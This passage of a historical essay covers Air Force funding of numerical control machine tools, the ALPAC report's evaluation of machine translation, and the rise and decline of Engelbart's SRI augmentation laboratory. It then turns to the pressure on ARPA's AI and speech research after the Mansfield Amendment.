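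The Air Force ordered 63 new machines and the conversion of 42 existing ones when only three numerical control systems existed. Noble cites an estimate that this brought public spending on numerical control to more than $62 million. The Air Force also paid contractors to learn to use and maintain the machines, and paid MIT to develop automatic ways of programming them. Toolmakers who had held back hurried to find control systems for their products.

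### Workshop control or complex parts?

Noble argues that numerical control won largely because managers wanted power over production and the Air Force wanted a technology suited to its own needs. Some of the engineers involved also said that managers wanted this power. Earl Troup of GE objected to record-playback because "the control of the machine remains with the machinist". Bethlehem Steel had asked GE for an automatic grinding machine, complaining that operators were setting their own output at perhaps eight finished rolls a day. GE had also lost a bitter strike in 1946. At Gisholt, a toolmaker that tried the Specialmatic, the engineer L. A. Leifer considered it a drawback that operators would decide the speeds and the order of operations.

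This is good evidence that managers' wish for control influenced the choice, though GE's engineers were recalling events from decades earlier. The evidence about the Air Force is weaker because vital records no longer existed when Noble began researching. Noble also wrote the book as a contribution to the labour movement, which is a reason to take the technical explanations seriously.

The main technical argument was that a recording can capture only what a machinist can do by hand. The Air Force was beginning to want parts that required a cutter to move along five axes at once, and a program can specify such a path even if nobody could steer it. Noble replies that most metalworking jobs were well within a machinist's abilities. The Air Force's order partly supports him, because only 5 of its 105 machines had five axes, and planners had first specified tracer control even for those. But Webster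 had a reason for buying the more general technology, since he believed that methods for following complex curves would also solve the simpler problem of moving a tool from one point to another.

Record-playback also copied any error in a template, and its motors added errors in both recording and playback. GE sold controls to toolmakers rather than to the factories that would use them, so small workshops that might have wanted the system hardly heard of it. Holmes recalled that GE had secured no orders when it moved him to other work around 1950. The Air Force's bulk purchase came several years later, so it cannot explain why record-playback failed at first, although it made a recovery much less likely. GE sold only one system, in a deal the Air Force arranged, and that system soon became a numerical one.

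The Specialmatic is a better case for Noble's argument, because it had to compete with a subsidised technology. Gisholt dropped it, especially after Giddings and Lewis, which had developed numerical control with Air Force money, took over Gisholt. Caruthers had looked for allies among the people his machine would have helped. At a 1960 trade show, he urged a senior United Auto Workers official to demand the Specialmatic, but the union did not take up the idea.

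Noble's view of what numerical control did to workers is more doubtful, and Kuttner and Fallows both questioned it in an exchange of letters in the New York Review of Books. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company, wrote that big aerospace plants, where programming and cutting were separate jobs, had fewer than 10 per cent of the installed machines. Most of the others were in small shops, where he thought the technology increased workers' skill. Fallows admired Noble's history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably removes skill. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* found that industries more exposed to computerized control between 1970 and 2010 raised their productivity and cut production jobs. None of this evidence compares numerical control with a machine like the Specialmatic, which hardly anybody used.

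### Bar-Hillel's case for a partnership

Research on automatic translation grew out of a memorandum that the mathematician Warren Weaver sent to about 200 acquaintances in July 1949. In 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, was probably the only person in the world working on it more than half-time. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that annual spending had risen from about $10,000 in 1952 to $3 million in 1958, half of it in the United States. By then he had concluded that the field's main goal, fully automatic high-quality translation, was unattainable. He had already reported this to one military sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, in his *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States* (1959).

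Bar-Hillel set out the argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to the 1960 survey. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," in a story about a child who has been looking for a toy box and finally finds it. Readers know at once that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Weaver had suggested that enough of the surrounding words would settle the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel answered that this was true only for intelligent readers, who bring knowledge the text does not contain, such as the usual sizes of boxes and pens.

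Bar-Hillel's colleagues proposed giving the machine that knowledge. He dismissed a machine with a universal encyclopedia as "utterly chimerical", because what people know is not a finite list. Somebody who knows that a room has eight chairs can infer that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would. He admitted that these sentences might be rare in scientific papers, but as long as any occurred, a service that promised human quality would need a person to correct the output.

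Bar-Hillel's argument was sound advice to sponsors in 1960, although he was wrong to rule out every "imaginable program", since today's language models routinely handle such sentences. He recommended that sponsors pay for a partnership between a machine and a "post-editor", who would correct its work, and find the best division of labour by experiment. He accused researchers of misleading themselves and their sponsors into waiting for full automation when a partly automated system was already possible.

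He also warned against designing the machine to pick the most likely word whenever it was uncertain. The result might read smoothly and be right 95 per cent of the time, but readers would have few clues about which 5 per cent was wrong. He preferred rougher output that gave the editor several possible words to choose from.

### What the ALPAC committee compared

The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CIA had been the main sponsors of this research. In October 1963 the NSF's director asked the National Academy of Sciences, on behalf of all three, to set up an advisory committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that two of the committee's members were former machine translation researchers who had become disillusioned with the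 field's progress.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) began by examining the demand for translation and found no shortage of translators. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Some analysts already had more translated material than they could use.

The psychologist John Carroll, a member of the committee, asked 36 people to rate the intelligibility of sentences from six translations of a Russian book on a nine-point scale. Among the 18 raters who knew no Russian, the three human translations averaged between 7.4 and 8.3, and the three unedited machine translations between 4.7 and 5.7. In a separate reading test cited by ALPAC, readers of unedited machine translations in physics were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. For post-edited translations,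 the figures were 11 and 13 per cent.

Machine translation was not faster in practice either. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, which used post-edited machine translation every day, took an average of 109 days per document, while the Joint Publications Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days. Most of the Air Force's delay came from editing, production and the queues between steps.

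For costs, ALPAC imagined an agency whose 50 analysts together read 11 million words of Russian a year:

| Method | Quality | Estimated annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| In-house translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Post-edited machine translation | Fair | $400,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Translators with machine aids | Excellent | $310,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
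| Unedited machine translation | Unsatisfactory | $80,000 or more |

Unedited output looks like a bargain until one counts the readers' time. ALPAC's formula for the saving *S* on each 1,000 words amounts to:

*S = H − M − NWT*

Here *H* and *M* are the costs of human and machine translation, *N* is the number of readers, *W* is the cost of a reader's hour and *T* is the extra reading time in hours. Machine translation cost $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words and human translation $21.60, a saving of $13.97 before counting reading time. Carroll's raters took about twice as long over machine output, so ALPAC set *T* at 0.08 hours. At $10 an hour, each reader added 80 cents, and the saving disappeared with the eighteenth reader. One agency usually distributed 175 copies. The result depends heavily on reading speed. With the 21 per cent slowdown from the separate reading test, machine translation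 would have saved money for up to 83 readers, but would still have lost money if each of the 175 copies had a reader.

Post-editing, the partnership Bar-Hillel had recommended, did little better. ALPAC asked 23 translators to translate one passage and post-edit a machine translation of another. Post-editing took about as long as translating. It cut the output of the four fastest translators by 34 per cent and raised that of the four slowest by 37 per cent. ALPAC called the Air Force's system "human-aided machine translation" because its editors were there to make up for the machine's failures. Licklider had made the same complaint about semi-automatic command centres. By then he was at IBM, and he told the committee he would not advise the company to start a machine translation service.

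ALPAC was much more impressed by a simple aid at the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim. A translator underlined difficult technical terms, a clerk punched them onto cards, and a computer printed their German equivalents in the order they appeared in the text. In a trial with four translators, those who used ordinary dictionaries and consulted experts took 66 per cent longer on average than those with the printed glossary. The glossary also reduced errors by a third.

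The trial was very small, and ALPAC underestimated the cost of using the aid. Its estimate of $310,000 assumed that aids would halve the translators' time, but the Mannheim average implies a saving of about 40 per cent. The estimate also leaves out the computer and the clerk. Correcting only the time saved raises the cost to about $340,000, which is still less than post-editing. But the cheapest acceptable method was to use the Joint Publications Research Service, which employed specialists part-time at home, without a computer.

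### Where the money went

ALPAC recommended supporting two kinds of work. The first was computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which it wanted sponsors to judge as science. The second was improving translation in practice, including ways to speed up human translators, tests of machine aids, and better reference works, some adapted from the dictionaries that researchers had built for automatic translation.

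Linguistics was the only field with a proposed budget. Pierce wrote a separate statement because scientists who reviewed the report feared that it would end support for linguistics as well. He proposed $2.5 million to $3 million a year for four or five centres and named the NSF as the most reasonable source. The committee wrote that it could not judge how much the government should spend on improving translation, and it did not assign that work to any agency.

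Hutchins concludes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Funding had begun to fall before the report. Georgetown's project, one of the largest, received none after 1963, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Air Force support fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $600,000 in 1963, then jumped to $2 million for a year before falling again. A few projects outlasted the report, including those at Wayne State University until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Hutchins also disputes ALPAC's well-known total of $20 million for the previous decade. He puts American spending on translation research at $12 million to $13 million, because much of the Air Force's money had gone into computer equipment.

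In the United States, ALPAC mainly ended funding. It recommended redirecting some of the money to translators' aids, but there is little sign that the sponsors did so. Hutchins follows the American projects into the 1970s and names no programme for aids that came out of the report. He does identify a successor in Europe, where a system ALPAC had praised at the European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg became the forerunner of the terminology database EURODICAUTOM. The system showed translators earlier sentences containing the terms they were looking up. The Community employed translators working in four languages, so it had its own reason to pay for the system.

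The remaining researchers kept the idea of a partnership between people and machines. Josselson (1971), who led the Wayne State project, described practical machine translation as a "symbiosis between Man and Machine", using Licklider's term from eleven years earlier. Automatic translation recovered under other sponsors. The German company Siemens revived the Texas project in 1978, and Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, dates the wider revival of research to the 1980s.

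### Evidence, buyers and a dominant funder

Good evidence was neither necessary nor sufficient for funding in these two cases. The Air Force ordered numerical control before any factory had used an MIT-type system in production, in 1957. ALPAC had trials and cost estimates that favoured translators' aids, but its findings were more useful for stopping a programme than for starting one. Agencies could stop a programme just by not renewing its grants, while starting one required a budget, engineers and an office willing to use the result.

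The Air Force paid for numerically controlled machines and the training needed to use them, so contractors took little risk. Human-centred tools had no such committed buyer, and the machinists and translators who stood to gain from them did not control purchasing. Government translators earned about $6,850 a year, and the whole American translation business, public and private, was worth only about $22 million, so a company had little reason to develop translation aids without a public customer. The Air Force's translation office also supplied its translations free within certain areas, so many readers had no bill that might have led them to ask for something cheaper.

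Concentrated funding made both outcomes more extreme. A single Air Force programme could get toolmakers competing to supply a technology they had avoided. In translation, three agencies relied on one committee's judgement, and researchers who disagreed with it had few other American sponsors to approach. The Lighthill report had a similar effect on British AI research in the 1970s. IPTO's managers had comparable power over interactive computing, and they could use it without a committee's approval.

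## Engelbart's augmentation laboratory, 1959–1977

Aids for machinists and translators never found a committed buyer, but Douglas Engelbart's laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, had public money for more than a decade. Its funders included the Air Force, ARPA and NASA. The laboratory's whole purpose was to make people better at solving hard problems, which made it one of the military-funded projects closest to pure augmentation.

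Engelbart serviced radar as a Navy technician at the end of the Second World War. In 1951 he concluded that humanity's problems were growing faster than its ability to cope with them, and he pictured himself working at a large screen with other people connected to the same computer. Rheingold (1985) recounts that when Engelbart applied to SRI in 1957, an interviewer advised him to keep the idea to himself because it would sound crazy.

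In a later history of the laboratory, which appears with Irby's *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, Engelbart recalled that specialists in every established field, including AI, translated his aim into their own terms. One information retrieval researcher grew angry when Engelbart would not agree that retrieval was all he was proposing. Engelbart concluded that he needed to develop his own framework before starting experiments, and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research gave him a small grant to do it.

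### A person and four kinds of help

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, his report to the Air Force, Engelbart (1962) argued that researchers should try to improve the whole system of a person and four aids: artifacts, language, methodology and training. Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Language is the concepts a person thinks with and the symbols for them. Methodology is the procedures a person uses to organise work, and training gives the person enough skill to use the other three effectively. He called this system H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained.

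Engelbart treated these as one system because a change in one part alters what is worth doing in the others. Writing a memo, for example, involves planning, composing, typing and distributing it, and the skill to decide which to do next. He imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts when the writer ran a stylus over them. This would speed up drafting, but the larger gain would come later, because a writer who could rearrange text easily could start with disorganized ideas, keep more elaborate files and eventually adopt methods that had been too laborious before. An office could therefore get little from the machine if it changed nothing else.

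Engelbart tested how much tools matter by tying a pencil to a brick and writing with it. He used a sentence that took 7 seconds to type and 20 seconds to write by hand with an ordinary pencil. Writing with the brick was slower and less precise, and he could only speed up by making the letters larger. One large-lettered attempt took 42 seconds and ran on to a second sheet. He then asked how a civilisation would have developed if its best pencil had been as heavy as a brick. He thought that record-keeping in commerce and government would probably have taken such a different form that society would have developed differently. He also thought that the effort of doing calculations and writing out careful arguments might have discouraged many people from trying to extend knowledge.

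Engelbart claimed only that the brick gave "a little intuitive substantiation" to his hypothesis that the means of handling symbols affects both language and thought. Even that overstates what the experiment showed, which was that a clumsy tool slows writing. A better tool than a pencil might bring a much smaller gain, because something other than writing speed might by then limit the thinker.

The report also described an imaginary architect working at a screen three feet wide, with a computer as "clerk". The architect chooses the shape of a building on a hillside, and the clerk draws it from any angle and works out that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. This is clearly augmentation, because the person sets the goal and makes the decisions. But in a later scene the clerk looks for inconsistencies in people's arguments and organises so much of the material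 that "the roles have reversed a little". Another program reviews a team's work and identifies the steps that contributed most, which amounts to scoring the members. Engelbart expected automation to grow inside his system, as long as it served the people using it.

### Bootstrapping

Engelbart proposed to augment computer programmers first. They already worked with computers, and researchers could set them realistic problems that needed little background reading. Their success was also easier to judge than that of most professionals, because a program either runs or does not. Above all, the researchers were programmers themselves, so any tool that helped programmers would help the laboratory build its next tool, a feedback process that became known as bootstrapping.

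Engelbart wanted four to six people to start with simple text editing and work upwards, with instructions to become better at their own jobs. He had once favoured controlled experiments with specially trained subjects, but by 1962 he thought a quick, rough version would teach the researchers more. He expected them to notice real progress without sophisticated measurements, because they would be able to write a program faster or find the flaws in somebody else's. If no gain was obvious after a year or so, it would be time for "more science".

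This was a sensible way to explore an unknown field cheaply. But it also let the builders judge their own tools, and it favoured tools that suited people like them. Engelbart foresaw the second difficulty and planned to divide the work once the basic idea was proven. One group would keep building advanced tools for researchers, while another would make practical systems for outsiders and have its own staff to study what they needed.

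### The sponsors and the lost first year

Several agencies paid for the work, often at the same time. The early dates and staffing below come from *Research on Computer Augmented Information Management* (Bourne, 1963), a report to the Air Force written within the programme. Most of the later details come from Engelbart's history.

| Sponsor | Period | Support |
|---|---|---|
| SRI | From 1959 | Early studies and some equipment |
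| Air Force Office of Scientific Research | From March 1961 | One researcher, for the framework |
| ARPA | From March 1963 to the mid-1970s | About five researchers at first, plus equipment |
| Air Force Electronic Systems Division | From May 1963 | The equivalent of two and a half researchers, for filing and searching |
| NASA | About 1964 to 1969 | Part of the cost of the laboratory's own computing |
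| Air Force's Rome Air Development Center | Mid-1960s to 1977 | Research money, and management of the other agencies' contracts |

Engelbart remembered the first Air Force grant as arriving by 1959, but Bourne wrote much closer to the event.

Engelbart struggled to find larger sums. In 1961 one agency sent a team of experts to visit him, then turned him down because Palo Alto was too far from the centres of computing for him to find good programmers. His prospects improved when Licklider arrived at ARPA in late 1962. Engelbart was, he wrote, "figuratively standing at the door" with a proposal, and Licklider could hardly refuse it after advertising human-computer symbiosis as his new direction.

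But Licklider attached the condition that Engelbart connect a display to the Q-32, the former SAGE back-up computer that the System Development Corporation was converting to time-sharing in Santa Monica. In his 1962 report, Engelbart had asked for a laboratory with ample computing power of its own and had advised leaving the development of time-sharing to others. The arrangement gave IPTO's time-sharing project a user and made the augmentation project depend on an unfinished machine in another city.

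Engelbart called that year "very unproductive", and Bourne's report shows how little the team could do. The team planned to put all the project's notes and reports into the computer, so that staff could search them while working and discover what the system lacked. After five months the test file held seven documents. Another 50 were on magnetic tape but had failed an automatic check of incoming text, and about 115 more were waiting on punched paper tape. One reel of tape could have held about 1,400 documents. The full system began to work too late for extensive testing, so the bootstrapping had barely started.

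Robert Taylor, then at NASA, rescued the project with an unexpected offer of support. The combined funding from NASA and ARPA allowed Engelbart to equip his own laboratory. Even the minicomputer that had managed the link to Santa Monica cost more than $100,000, and somebody had to reload it from paper tape after a crash.

According to Rheingold, ARPA offered Engelbart's laboratory $1 million for a time-sharing computer and about $500,000 a year for research. Rheingold says Taylor made the offer for ARPA in 1964, but Taylor did not take charge of ARPA's computing office until 1966, so the date may be too early. The annual sum was about two-thirds of what the National Research Council estimates MIT's Project MAC spent on AI each year. The laboratory also received money from the Air Force and NASA, so it was not poorly funded compared with the AI centres.

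### Testing the mouse

Engineers disagreed about the best device for selecting text to edit on a screen, so the laboratory compared several. The Doug Engelbart Institute says the experiments began in late 1963 or early 1964 and names the engineer Bill English as their manager. The candidates included a joystick, a tablet called the Grafacon, a lever worked by the knee and a light pen held against the screen. Engelbart added what became the mouse, a device from his old notes. It was a wooden block that rolled on two wheels, one for each direction of movement.

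A computer ran the tests at the laboratory's only workstation. The experimenters measured how long people took to select something on the screen and how often they selected the wrong thing, and they included the time needed to correct mistakes. Including this time can change how the devices rank. Suppose one device takes 1.5 seconds but misses one time in five, and each miss takes another 3 seconds to correct. Its average with corrections is 2.1 seconds, so a device that takes 2 seconds and never misses is better.

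Engelbart wrote that the mouse consistently beat the other devices for fast and accurate selection. Card, English and Burr (1978), summarising the results English and Engelbart had published in 1967, also report that it was the fastest, but English was an author of both papers, so this is not an independent confirmation. The laboratory then left the other devices attached to the workstation for some months and let people use whichever they liked, and everybody chose the mouse.

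The designers had assumed that people would point and give commands all day, and they tested the devices for that kind of work, so the result is weaker evidence about occasional users. It also concerned only one small action, selecting words, which a person can do quickly without thinking any better.

Engelbart judged the system as a whole mainly from experience of using it. By 1968 he had a workstation in his office and had "just started 'living' on it". The laboratory also tried a more formal study of training, to test whether a computer could help people learn the keyset. This was a pad of five keys that the user pressed in combinations, like piano chords, to produce letters. The experimenters could find no difference because everybody learned it so fast, with or without the computer's help.

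### NLS and the 1968 demonstration

The laboratory's main product was NLS, the oN-Line System. Its users wrote and edited documents that combined text and drawings, arranged them in outlines and followed links between passages. They could reduce a long document to the first line of each paragraph, then expand the part they wanted. Most people worked with the mouse in the right hand and the keyset in the left, and used an ordinary keyboard for longer typing. Programmers used NLS to write NLS, and stored explanations and diagrams beside the code.

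Fewer visitors came than Engelbart had hoped, so he applied for a special session at the Fall Joint Computer Conference in San Francisco. On 9 December 1968 he sat on stage with a mouse and a keyset while a projector showed his screen to an audience of more than a thousand. The computer was 30 miles away in Menlo Park, connected by a telephone line and two microwave links. Over 90 minutes he sorted a shopping list into categories, followed links, and brought up colleagues' faces beside their work. At one point he and Bill Paxton, who was in Menlo Park, shared a screen and passed control of it back and forth.

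Engelbart gambled research money on the 1968 demonstration. He recalled that his contacts at ARPA and NASA in effect had to say "Don't tell me!", because a failure would have got them all into trouble. He opened by showing the names of ARPA, NASA and the Air Force on the screen. The Conversation's *In 1968, computers got personal* argues that only the public sector had the money and patience for work so far from any commercial use.

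The audience stood to applaud. Charles Irby, an engineer who had come without knowing what to expect, sought out English afterwards and soon joined the laboratory. Engelbart thought the whole world would now start augmenting, but he wrote that "it didn't happen."

### A library for the ARPANET

NLS still served people who shared one computer, and the ARPANET could give Engelbart a much larger group of users. Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, say he was sceptical of the network at first. But at a meeting of ARPA's contractors in April 1967, he volunteered to run the ARPANET's Network Information Center, which would collect documents about the network and answer users' questions. His staff were unhappy when he told them.

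Engelbart saw the center as the next stage of bootstrapping. He expected people at other sites to come for information, begin using NLS to get it, and then work together through the system. His team built a Journal for this purpose. It gave each contribution a permanent number, allowed no later changes, and let authors link comments to earlier entries. The laboratory's own Journal grew to more than 30,000 entries in five years.

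Most of the network's users wanted the center to be a library. When Engelbart asked the other contractors what it should do, some saw little need for a center and others wanted it to lead the design of the whole network. ARPA gave him no specific guidelines. By the time the center went online in late 1971, simpler electronic mail programs were becoming available, and NLS mail and the Journal never became popular outside the laboratory. According to the Computer History Museum, NLS was also hard to learn and too demanding for the slow connections of the time, so many people used cruder but faster tools to reach the center's information.

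Serving outsiders also changed the research. Engelbart's team gave up its fast local displays and worked through the same remote service as its customers to experience what they did. This was consistent with bootstrapping, but the researchers lost the quick response and built-in graphics that had made the 1968 system impressive. In October 1973 Richard Watson, one of the laboratory's managers, wrote that the team had often seen the network's needs "in NLS terms" and had therefore misjudged them. He added that the center's work often came second to Engelbart's larger aims, and that new research kept disrupting the system the service depended on.

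Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the center, answered the same day that her staff were tired of being a "foster child". Engelbart's 1962 plan had assigned research tools and practical systems to separate groups. The laboratory created separate groups for development and operations in 1973, but both still depended on NLS.

### The 1972 experiments and the departures

Engelbart also applied his theory to the laboratory's own organisation, since H-LAM/T included methods and training as well as machines. In January 1972 he divided the staff into four discussion groups, known as PODs, with a compulsory meeting of at least two hours a week. The groups discussed subjects ranging from child-rearing to drugs, then turned to the laboratory itself. Staff complained that they had no clear roles or goals, that service was crowding out research, and that "Doug goes off in a corner and hatches ideas". By July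 the chairman of the committee overseeing the groups was writing that perhaps they had "earned oblivion". An outside consultant found that Engelbart's relations with everyone else dominated the laboratory more than a leader's relations with staff do in most workplaces.

Some of the staff then took up Erhard Seminars Training (EST), a commercial self-improvement course whose methods critics have called abusive. Engelbart offered to pay half the $150 fee. Bardini and Friedewald interpret what followed as a search for scapegoats that ended with Engelbart himself. Their main source is a fictionalised 1982 account by Jacques Vallée, supported by later interviews with Vallée and others who were there. The meetings and complaints are well documented in the Journal, but the story of persecution should be treated with more caution.

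Several of the laboratory's leading engineers, including English and Jeff Rulifson, left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which had plenty of money and later developed a simpler mouse-driven computer. Taylor, who had left ARPA in 1969, did some of the hiring. According to the Computer History Museum, people joked bitterly that Engelbart ran a training programme for PARC.

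### When did the money stop?

Accounts differ on when ARPA's funding ended. Bardini and Friedewald write that ARPA stopped funding the laboratory in 1974. Engelbart wrote that ARPA and the Rome center provided significant support until 1977, though from 1974 more of it paid for applications for other organisations, with goals that other people had set. He also spoke of twelve continuous years of ARPA funding from 1963, which would put the end in 1975. Most likely, money for his own research programme largely ended in 1974, while contracts for services and specific products continued.

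The laboratory's staff grew from about 18 people in 1969 by Engelbart's count, or some 30 by Bardini and Friedewald's, to about 45 in 1976. Over the same period, the research it existed for nearly stopped. Engelbart wrote that the pursuit of augmentation along his own lines "virtually stopped".

In 1977 SRI decided that a large computing service did not belong in a research institute and invited bids for it. SRI chose Tymshare, a Cupertino company that already ran the computer for the laboratory's outside customers. Tymshare renamed the system Augment and sold it as office software. By 1978 five or six mainframe computers were running it, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Engelbart's Role in Early Computer Networking*.

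### Why the laboratory failed

The poor fit between NLS and its new users is the strongest explanation, and the order of events supports it. On 13 January 1972, twelve days before Engelbart launched the discussion groups, Watson reported that people at a network meeting had treated the laboratory as "somewhat of a joke". Internal conflict made the problem harder to solve, but it did not create that reputation, and it does not explain why engineers had already left for PARC.

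Engelbart answered the charge that NLS was too difficult by arguing that a bicycle is harder to learn than a tricycle but worth a few hours of practice. This is a good argument for people who would use NLS every day. His own children had learned the keyset's code in less than a week, but a programmer in Illinois who needed one document from the Network Information Center had no reason to spend even that long. Through bootstrapping, the laboratory had gathered years of evidence about people who used NLS all day, but very little about anybody else.

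ARPA's indifference also mattered, though it came late. The agency had supported the laboratory for about a decade through four directors of its computing office, but Watson complained in 1973 that ARPA had given "little or no feedback or guidance" about what it wanted from the laboratory. Licklider and Taylor had backed Engelbart because they shared his aims. After Taylor left the agency, the laboratory had no equally committed patron there, just as ARPA came under pressure to fund work with clear military uses. SRI did not fill the gap. Most of its laboratories were loose collections of small, changing projects, and Engelbart wanted the kind of long commitment that physicists got for a particle accelerator.

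A sponsor under that pressure would have wanted to know how much better people thought with NLS, and Engelbart had no figure to give. Better thinking is hard to measure in diplomats or executives, whose problems may last for years and never have an agreed solution. Engelbart had chosen programmers partly to avoid this difficulty, and his 1962 report named two usable tests: the time needed to write a program to a given specification and the time needed to understand and repair an existing one. Comparing programmers with and without NLS would have measured at least one kind of gain. This might not have saved the laboratory, since the German translators' glossary had been tested in such a trial and still led to no American programme. But ARPA's later directors, who had not chosen Engelbart themselves, would have had evidence besides the 1968 demonstration in San Francisco.

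## The demand for military results, 1969–1980

Engelbart lost his ARPA research money when the whole agency was under pressure to show how its work helped the armed forces. Part of the pressure came from Congress. During the Vietnam War many people objected to the military's hold over university science, and Senator Mike Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to pay for more of it. In November 1969 Congress adopted the Mansfield Amendment as part of *Public Law 91-121* (1969). The amendment barred the Defense Department from using that year's funds for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

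The strict wording lasted less than a year. From October 1970, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only that research have a "potential relationship" to a military function, and let the Secretary of Defense decide whether it did. The same law called for a larger share of the government's basic research money to go through the National Science Foundation.

### How the department applied the rule

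Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, to check how the department had carried out his amendment. GAO's report, *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, appeared in June 1970. Nobody had defined the key terms for project reviewers, and officials told the auditors that almost any project could count as relevant if someone described it in the right phrases.

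The Defense Department reviewed about 6,600 projects, of which the Army, Navy and Air Force disqualified 434. The rejected work accounted for only about 2 per cent of the year's basic research money. The Navy gave up a 14-year study of diet and tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. ARPA reviewed about 400 projects and rejected none.

GAO thought ARPA had been too generous, and one of the projects it questioned would give two universities nearly $9.6 million to develop computer methods to help behavioural scientists call up data, build models and test predictions. ARPA defended the project with a long list of military uses, such as finding harbours deep enough to develop and working out why a few fighter pilots in Korea had shot down so many aircraft. The auditors objected that the methods would serve research on any subject, military or not, and suggested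 that the National Science Foundation was a better sponsor. The same objection applies to most general tools for thought, and to general AI research such as proving theorems by machine, because the more uses a tool has, the harder it is to tie to one military function.

The pressure at ARPA began before the amendment. The agency's director told a House committee that he and his deputy had already reviewed every project for military value in late 1967 and early 1968. He said the new law added a written statement of relevance for each project. Its direct effect on ARPA was therefore small, but managers now had to keep explaining their research to people outside the field.

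### A budget line for AI

Lawrence Roberts, who took over IPTO at the end of the 1960s, made its work easier to explain and therefore to question. Licklider had funded AI inside larger projects such as MIT's Project MAC. Roberts grouped contracts into named programmes, including one for AI, and presented each to Congress. He told Norberg that Congress seldom paid for something new but would usually let an existing programme grow by 10 or 20 per cent. So he started projects with money he already had, grouped them under a heading and asked for more. He remembered the office's budget reaching about $50 million a year, but the congressional figures Norberg showed him were lower, at about $28 million for 1971.

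A separate budget line for AI lets officials ask what the money has produced. According to the National Research Council, ARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell under Roberts, but demands for interim reports and tangible results grew, and researchers began to feel constrained. Roberts protected them partly by rewording the descriptions of their projects. When Norberg asked whether the AI and speech projects supported military roles, Roberts answered, "More than they were before they were restated." He also kept basic research funding at roughly its old level and put most of the budget growth into applied work, where military relevance was easier to argue.

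### The speech programme and its disputed test

Roberts started Speech Understanding Research in 1971 to build a computer that could understand continuous speech. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it. Its chairman, John Pierce, who had also chaired ALPAC, called the goal impossible, as Roberts remembered it. Roberts wanted a system that knew 10,000 words and could understand anybody. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, proposed a more modest target of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund another five.

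The National Research Council reports that Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. Carnegie Mellon and the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated other systems, but nobody tested the one that SRI and the System Development Corporation had built together.

ARPA and its contractors had not settled the details of the test when the programme began, and they argued about the results. The difficulty of a task with a 1,000-word vocabulary depends on which sentences are permitted, who speaks, and how long the machine may take. If any word can follow any other, the machine has to choose among 1,000 possibilities at each step, but restricting the sentences can reduce that to an average of 20. Some researchers and ARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed, and the agency ended it without the second five years. Licklider later said that the project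 had met its main objectives but that "that wasn't enough to save it", because it had no conspicuously good device to show.

Speech recognition could have served either augmentation or automation. Licklider had wanted it for commanders who could not type, but it could also let a machine monitor radio traffic in place of a person, and the head of ARPA soon supported this second use.

### Shakey and the Lighthill report

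Robotics was more exposed to the demand for military results than speech research was, because its sponsors expected a machine that could act in the world. By the early 1970s SRI's wheeled robot Shakey could find its way around a few rooms and push blocks. Even this required new methods of planning and vision. Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, listed the conditions each of the robot's actions required and the changes it would make. To move a box into the next room, for example, the robot had to be beside the box and the door had to be open. STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would lead from the current situation to the goal.

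The National Research Council counts the STRIPS planning method and SRI's work on vision as lasting achievements. It also notes that SRI's AI programme drew heavy criticism once its funders' expectations changed. Officers who had been promised a robot scout saw little value in STRIPS, even though it would be useful for decades.

Britain's research council asked the mathematician James Lighthill, who had no expertise in AI, to survey the field. His 1973 survey gave sceptics a wider argument by suggesting that the field's successes came from modelling in older disciplines and owed little to AI itself. He was especially critical of robotics. The Defense Department then set up a panel, known as the American Study Group, to assess ARPA's AI programme. Although the panel included leading AI researchers, it raised some of the same questions.

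Lighthill's effect on American funding is uncertain. The National Research Council credits his report and the American panel with moving ARPA's money out of robotics and towards research with a definite military mission. But it also quotes the AI researcher Saul Amarel, who said the Lighthill report "didn't affect this country". Licklider's long account of the pressures on AI in 1975 gives Amarel's view some support, since it does not mention Lighthill. ARPA had been asking about military value for years before the report, which probably strengthened a case that Pentagon officials were already making.

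### Licklider's message of April 1975

Licklider returned to run IPTO in 1974. In January 1975 George Heilmeier became director of ARPA. Heilmeier was an engineer who had managed research at the electronics company RCA and then worked in the Pentagon's research directorate, where he followed the American panel's work. He had also heard many complaints about IPTO from other defence offices. On Easter Sunday 1975 Licklider began a message to his main contractors, among them McCarthy, Newell and the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum. He added to it as he learned more and sent it three days later, on 2 April.

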